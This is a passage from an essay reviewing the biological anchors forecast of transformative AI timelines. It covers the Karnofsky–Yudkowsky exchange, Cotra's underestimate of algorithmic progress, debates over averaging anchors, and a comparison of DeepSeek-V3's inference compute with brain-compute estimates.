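Karnofsky replied that a better method would only bring the date forward, which is compatible with treating the forecast as an upper bound. Yudkowsky had anticipated this reply. The bound holds only if the compute-intensive method works at all, and he suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Karnofsky thought that a fairly similar architecture would probably work.

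Yudkowsky also finds the date suspicious. Cotra's median was thirty years away, and he cites a half-joking law, credited to Charles Platt, that forecasters always place strong AI thirty years in the future. Karnofsky answers that people who accept her analysis reach very different dates, from under 15 years away to his own estimate of 40. He also defends the record of brain-based forecasts, citing the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that human-level AI would arrive between 2010 and 2020. Karnofsky considers that prediction impressive compared with the common view that such AI was far off.

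### The record since 2020

Events have favored Karnofsky on whether the route works. Alexander finds that the scaling laws, which relate compute to performance, have mostly held and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. He considers the practice of letting models compute for longer before they answer, which spread around 2024, too small a change to count as a new paradigm. But Yudkowsky was closer on the date, since he expected AI well before 2050 whether deep learning succeeded quickly or something replaced it.

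Alexander blames the late median on Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that efficiency would grow by about 30% a year, but it grew by about 200%. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because she expected slower progress on transformative tasks. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, such as the image task in that study. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other major part of the model.

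Alexander puts the gap between the AI of 2020 and the goal at about twelve orders of magnitude. Effective compute would close this gap in 22 years if it grew 3.6-fold a year, and in 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold. To bring the date forward by the same ten years by changing only the brain estimate, Cotra would have had to lower it about a thousandfold, to 1e12 FLOP/s. Unlike an error in the brain estimate, an error in the growth rate compounds every year.

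When John Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations, but those are also forecasts, and only the arrival of transformative AI could confirm the compute requirement.

The record also supports the complaint that Cotra's range was too narrow. Her model gave less than 10% probability to dates as early as the median forecast in early 2026. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had identified a cause unrelated to the brain. Cotra used single values for the growth of algorithmic efficiency and the fall in compute prices when she should have used distributions.

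Other critics object to averaging the anchors. Averaging can produce a good estimate from rough guesses if each is off by a factor of two or so, because the errors partly cancel, but not from baseless guesses, and the evolution anchor, which relies on a count of nematodes, looks baseless. Alexander replies that removing every anchor except the most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result. So the averaging did little harm to the median, but the remaining anchor could still be wrong.

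Averaging also affects the width of the forecast. Commenters in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* discuss combining two normal distributions of the same quantity by weighting each mean by the inverse of its variance. If the estimates are independent, the result is always narrower than either input. Cotra instead treats her anchors as rival hypotheses, so disagreement among them widens her range. Her approach is safer because the anchors are not independent measurements of the same quantity.

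### Comparison with existing models

The size of existing models provides a more direct check on the brain estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s. A language model performs about two FLOP per active parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) it processes. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, or about 7e10 FLOP. At five tokens per second, roughly the speed at which a person reads, it needs about 4e11 FLOP/s, about 2,700 times less than the brain estimate. A model with ten times as many active parameters would still need 270 times less.

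The calculation leaves out the compute needed to relate each token to earlier text, which grows with the length of the text. Reasoning also takes compute, so a model that generates 100 tokens of reasoning for every token of its answer needs about 4e13 FLOP/s to answer at the same pace, which is within Carlsmith's plausible range.

A text model also doesn't do everything a brain does. It doesn't process a continuous stream of sight, sound, touch and smell, control a body, or regulate organs, and its parameters stay fixed while it works, whereas a person keeps learning. For many jobs this is an advantage. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that a call center worker's brain has to keep its visual areas and athletic reflexes running during a phone call, which a machine could do without. A commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* guessed, in a comparison with GPT-3, that language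 accounts for a tenth of the brain. If so, the appropriate benchmark is 1e14 FLOP/s, and DeepSeek-V3 at reading speed still uses about 270 times less.
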